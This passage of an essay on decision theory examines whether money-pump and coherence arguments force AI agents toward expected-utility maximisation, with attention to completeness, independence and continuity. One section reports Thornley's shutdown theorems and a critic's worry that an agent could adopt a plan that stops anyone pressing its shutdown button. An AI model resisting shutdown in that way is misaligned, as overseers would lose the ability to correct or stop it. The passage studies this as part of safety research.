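His argument is most convincing for trade-offs between resources. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. A consistent exchange rate would have prevented this, but so would valuing an orange above any number of apples, since Alice would then never have sold an orange. Avoiding waste therefore doesn't require an exchange rate or continuity.

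### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the general claim. The vNM theorem links expected utility to four axioms, but neither it nor Savage's theorem mentions losses or dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Yudkowsky's own candidate for the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies but assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

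The disagreement is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* notes that the vNM theorem counts as one if we use the term loosely for any result connecting rationality axioms with expected utility. But the mistake Thornley describes is common. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticises Omohundro's prediction, says the vNM theorem shows that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is exploitable.

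To show that violating the axioms leads to losses, we need a money pump for each axiom. Money pumps rest on further premises about how agents choose, which Gustafsson (2022) states explicitly in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He asks what rationality requires, whereas Omohundro and Yudkowsky predict what machines will do, so a premise that is plausible for his purpose may not support their predictions.

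Gustafsson's pumps work on agents with foresight. If you knew about all three pizza trades in advance, you would stop at pineapple, because accepting onion would lead you back to mushroom. Suppose instead that you have an onion slice, and a trader plans to offer you pineapple and then, if you refuse, mushroom. The trader will go away for a penny. You know that if you refused pineapple, you would accept mushroom, since you prefer it to onion. You would therefore accept pineapple to avoid ending up with mushroom. Since you prefer onion to pineapple, you pay the penny to keep a slice that you could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

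This argument assumes that you would pay at least a little to get what you prefer. It also assumes separability, which means that at each point you consider only what can still happen. Most defences of agents that violate independence reject separability.

### Charging for a coin flip

Suppose an agent values a lottery between outcomes X and Y at √(p(1−p)), where p is the chance of X, and subtracts 0.01 for every dollar it pays. A sure outcome is worth 0, and a fair coin flip between X and Y is worth 0.5. If the agent has X, it will pay $10 to replace it with a flip. Once the coin lands, the agent has a sure outcome again, so it will pay another $10 for a new flip. After ten rounds it has paid $100, and its odds of X and Y are the same as if it had stopped after the first.

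Foresight prevents most of this loss. If the agent knows there will be exactly ten offers, it knows it will buy the last flip whatever it has by then. The earlier flips would not change the final odds, so it refuses them and pays $10 in total.

Yudkowsky's money pump for independence has the same weakness. It uses a version of the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a 50% chance of nothing mixed in, so these preferences violate independence. Yudkowsky's trader tosses a coin to decide whether you get nothing or face the first choice. Before the toss, you pay a penny to switch from the $1 million to the $5 million gamble. If the toss lets you continue, you pay another penny to switch back. But if you foresee that you will switch back,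 you have no reason to pay for the first switch.

Gustafsson's version charges the agent in advance. Suppose our agent has a ticket for one fair toss, which gives X on heads and Y on tails. A trader announces that if the coin lands tails, the agent may exchange Y for a second fair toss at no cost. The agent knows that it would accept. Its overall chance of X would then be 75%, and that lottery is worth only √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. The trader offers to withdraw the exchange for $5. If the agent pays, it keeps its original ticket, worth 0.5, and loses 0.05 for the $5. That leaves 0.45, which is more than 0.433, so it pays.

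If the agent had refused both offers, it would have got the same outcome as it did, whether the coin landed heads or tails, and had $5 more. The agent therefore takes a sure loss even though it foresaw every step.

*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of Gustafsson's book, objects that his pumps for other axioms presuppose completeness, and Thornley makes a similar point. Gustafsson's argument for the full independence axiom does presuppose it. But the pump above only needs an agent that prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the corresponding mixture of A and C. It would still work if the agent couldn't compare some other options.

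Gustafsson needs more premises for agents that violate independence without reversing a preference. The earlier agent, for example, prefers an on-time parcel to a late one but is indifferent between them when each comes with a 1% chance of a crash. If it cares about money, it should also prefer an on-time parcel minus a cent to a late one. When both options carry the chance of a crash, losing the cent should make it prefer the late parcel, which is the reversal Gustafsson needs. The agent can avoid this only by not minding the loss of the cent when a crash is possible, and then it has no reason to refuse when someone asks for its money.

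A related money pump works against agents that dislike unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". An agent that judges each bet by its worst-case chance of winning has the same preferences. Suppose a fair coin decides whether such an agent gets a bet on "red or yellow" or a bet on black. In the first case it would pay $2 to swap to "black or yellow", and in the second it would pay $2 to swap to red. Before the toss, its chance of winning is one half with or without the swaps, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. If it foresees that it will spend $2 for no gain, it will pay a trader $1 in advance not to offer the swaps.

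### Sticking to a plan

The agent with the ticket pays $5 only because it expects to accept the second toss. If it could rely on itself to refuse, it would keep the ticket and pay nothing. Decision theorists call sticking to a plan in this way resolute choice, and Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended versions of it. The host with two guests has an understandable reason to be resolute. If the coin has picked chicken, the guest who wanted steak has already had a fair chance, and tossing again would give that guest a 75% chance overall.

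Garrabrant defends the couple who planned to move to Atlanta if Bob's California job fell through. Suppose it does, and a trader offers to let them move to Boston instead for a penny. They refuse, even though they would have chosen Boston if California had never been possible. They are still following the plan that was fairest when Bob had an 80% chance of the job. Garrabrant calls this updateless, because they don't fully act on the news. He adds that they could do the same without having made a plan, by working out what they would have planned.

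The couple therefore can't be pumped in this way, but the defence has problems. One reader asked what "prefer" means for a couple that seems to prefer Boston to Atlanta and still turns down the swap. It is also unclear which earlier moment should count, since the fair fallback depends on how likely the job is. If the chance rose from 1% to 80% over a month and then fell to zero, the couple would need a rule for choosing between Boston and Atlanta.

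Gustafsson rejects every form of resolute choice he finds in the literature. In one form, the agent follows its plan even though it now prefers not to. He considers this irrational, because the agent's current preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. In another, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. He counts this as a success for the argument, because the agent escapes it by giving up the preferences it was meant to challenge.

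An agent might also make itself unable to abandon the plan. Gustafsson doubts that a person can do this by adopting a plan. He argues that if an agent can lock itself in, that is an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and we could attach a price to it. Finally, an agent might value keeping to its plan for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that once the alternative is gone, its loss is a sunk cost, which a rational agent ignores.

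These replies are weaker as predictions about AI systems than as claims about rationality. Developers can build a program that stores a plan and carries it out without reconsidering, whether or not doing so is rational. A program may also be able to delete the part of itself that would accept a second toss. If deleting it costs $2, the agent loses $2 instead of paying the trader $5, and if deleting it is free, the agent loses nothing. An agent that can commit itself therefore never loses more than the cost of commitment, provided it knows about the trap in time.

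Changing its preferences could even turn the agent into an expected-utility maximiser. After the coin lands heads, it could adopt X as its goal, like the successor that two merging AI systems could build. No one could then sell it another toss, and Omohundro's prediction would come true after the first toss.

Resolute agents need more computation because they have to plan for all branches together instead of using the ordinary Bellman equation. A capable agent might therefore adopt independence to save computing time, even if no trader could exploit it for violating independence.

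We can also defend the host by describing outcomes more fully. If a dinner is worth 1 whenever a single fair toss chose the dish, and 0 otherwise, the host maximises expected utility over whole histories. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes the general problem with this defence, though it argues that coherence arguments do have some force. Any observed behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, so knowing that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do. An agent that twitches forever may like that history best. Someone who pays an airline to fly them away and back ends up at home with less money, but hasn't been exploited.

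Gustafsson avoids this problem by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. He argues that it is irrational for an agent to care, for its own sake, about whether it has been money-pumped. His arguments depend on this restriction, but a designer could build an agent that does care. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) adds that a system without preferences of the relevant kind may face no pressure towards coherence.

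### Almost a money pump for continuity

Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity only "almost" a money-pump argument. The delivery robot ranks avoiding a lost parcel strictly above punctuality, and we can assume that money is also a lower priority. It would give up $10 to have a parcel arrive on time rather than late. It also prefers a late parcel to any gamble between an on-time parcel and a lost one. By transitivity, it prefers an on-time parcel minus $10 to every such gamble.

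Now suppose the robot faces a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the parcel and will otherwise deliver it on time. It pays a trader $10 to remove the risk, and would pay the same if the chance were one in a trillion. An expected-utility maximiser that valued the parcel at $1,000 would pay at most a ten-thousandth of a cent to remove the one-in-a-billion risk.

The robot's $10 is almost always wasted, but in one case in a billion it saves the parcel, and the robot prefers that outcome to what would have happened if it had refused. Refusing therefore doesn't dominate paying. As the risk shrinks, the trade gets arbitrarily close to a sure loss, but it becomes one only when the risk is exactly zero, and then the robot won't pay.

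Gustafsson also constructs the reverse case, in which an agent prefers any chance of some wonderful outcome to a merely good outcome. The agent pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of the wonderful outcome. The trader almost always keeps the money and gives nothing in return, though here too the agent sometimes gets what it paid for.

To close the gap, Gustafsson adds a premise that rational agents also avoid paying a fixed amount for something that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the premise about sure losses, though he still finds it compelling. But the new premise is itself close to a continuity axiom. It rules out preferring to pay at every positive risk but not at zero risk, as the robot does. Anyone who thinks that safety should outrank money without limit has therefore already rejected the premise.

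Gustafsson also objects that an agent that values one outcome infinitely more than another would pay any finite sum for any increase in the better outcome's probability, however small, which seems fanatical. Many people would agree, but this is a criticism of what the agent values, and it doesn't show that the agent defeats its own aims.

### Could another argument exclude ranked priorities?

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether any coherence theorem excludes lexicographic preferences. The best answer was no, because lexicographic preferences are a limiting case of ordinary utility. If the ranked utilities are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, we can combine them as

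u₁ + u₂/a + u₃/a² + …

and let a grow without limit.

A finite series of offers involves only finitely many lotteries. If the list of priorities is also finite, an expected-utility maximiser with a sufficiently large value of a ranks these lotteries exactly as the lexicographic agent does, so the two make the same choices. If a trader could force a sure loss on the lexicographic agent, the same offers would force one on the expected-utility maximiser, which is impossible. The robot that puts safety first is therefore immune to every finite money pump, although no single value of a works for all problems.

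Another reader proposed, then withdrew, a continuous-time example in which the agent was supposed to keep waiting for a better prize until it was certain to get nothing. The agent can stop at any time t from 0 to 1. If it stops at t, it gets nothing with probability t, and otherwise gets an outcome that scores 1 + t on its first priority. The expected score on that priority is (1−t)(1+t) = 1 − t², which is highest at t = 0, so the agent stops immediately.

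Even a successful trap with endlessly many choices would prove little, because expected-utility maximisers have trouble with such problems too. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a trader offers more and more money, but an agent that accepts every offer must return it all and pay a penalty. Gustafsson argues that an agent with foresight won't accept every offer, but must still forgo a sure gain, because wherever it stops, one more trade would have earned it more. He concludes that paying for what you could have kept is a sign of irrationality, but forgoing a sure gain isn't.

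An agent with ranked priorities might still drop the lower ones to save resources. Exact ties on the first priority are rare, so the lower ones seldom matter, and thinking about them uses resources. Some readers concluded that a lexicographic agent would want to modify itself to care only about its first priority. The robot would prefer this by its own ranking if the saved resources could reduce the risk of loss even slightly, and the modified robot would satisfy continuity. But if no action could reduce the risk further, dropping the lower priorities would gain it nothing and could make its delivery late.

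Readers also discussed whether computers can have discontinuous preferences at all. One argued for continuity on the grounds that all computable functions are continuous. Suppose a program reads the digits of a number one at a time and has to respond differently if the number is exactly 1. After reading 1.00000, or any longer string of zeros, it still can't rule out a later nonzero digit, so it can't compute a function that jumps at 1.

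This fact concerns functions of numbers with endless digits, whereas the continuity axiom concerns preferences over lotteries, as the reader who raised the argument acknowledged. Critics added that an agent that violates the axiom has no utility function that could be uncomputable. If utility functions did cause trouble for computers, that could be a reason to build agents without them. Another reply was that a program can compare numbers exactly if it receives them in a finite form. For example, a robot that receives its risks as fractions, such as 1/1,000, can tell when two of them are equal.

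The argument does identify a practical problem. If the robot estimates its risks to ever more decimal places, it can never confirm a tie, so it never considers punctuality. An expected-utility maximiser can stop when its estimates are close enough, because a small error loses it only a little utility. Strict priorities are safe from money pumps, but a common way to approximate them is to treat close estimates as ties. If the robot does this, its preferences can form a cycle, as the earlier example with tolerances showed, and a trader can pump it just like the person with the pizza.

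### Completeness

An agent has a gap between two options if it doesn't prefer either one and isn't indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Slightly improving one, for example by adding a dollar to the egg, may not make the agent prefer it, and the same is true of happiness and justice.

Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. You swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against your preferences, but you have lost a dollar. To avoid this, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. You would then refuse the egg alone, because you have already given up the egg and the dollar. He proves that if your strict preferences are transitive and you know what trades are coming, this policy never requires you to act against a preference.

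Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that makes an agent with gaps pay in advance, but it assumes that the agent might choose either option whenever there is a gap between them. He considers a policy similar to Thornley's, keeping to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it, and concedes that it would block his pump if rationality required it. He again objects that options you can no longer have shouldn't matter. As with resolute choice, this objection doesn't prevent an engineer from building an agent that follows the policy.

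*Why Not Subagents* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be maximising a utility function. Thornley answers that they consider only one rule for agents with gaps in their preferences, which is to refuse any trade that would leave the agent worse off according to at least one of its utility functions. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems to show that agents with gaps need not play strictly dominated strategies.

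The dispute matters because Thornley wants to use gaps in AI systems' preferences to make the systems safe to switch off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button. An agent with suitable gaps might leave the button alone. But each time the agent follows Thornley's policy, it acts a little more as if its preferences were complete. Once you have traded the egg and the dollar for the album, you treat the album as better than the egg. A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that what matters for shutdown is what the agent ends up doing. If it settles on a plan that stops anyone pressing the button, it doesn't help that its preferences also permitted other plans.

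The case for completeness also depends partly on continuity. By Dubra's theorem, an agent that satisfies independence but has incomplete preferences must violate one of two continuity axioms. If a money pump could force a sure loss on agents that violate either axiom, it would therefore also count against incomplete preferences, but Gustafsson's argument for continuity does not establish a sure loss.

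### Testing an AI system

We can look for some of these violations in a trained model's choices. A tester can check for a gap by letting the model swap one option for another, then offering the first option back with a small bonus. If the model was indifferent between the two options, it should accept, so a refusal suggests a gap. The tester can check independence by presenting both Allais choices and seeing whether the model's preference reverses. But a reversal wouldn't show that anyone could exploit the model. To show that, the tester would have to let the model plan ahead and then check whether it sticks to its plan after the coin lands.

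Continuity is harder to test. A tester could charge a fixed fee to remove smaller and smaller risks, but a model that still pays when the risk is one in a billion might stop paying when it is one in a trillion.
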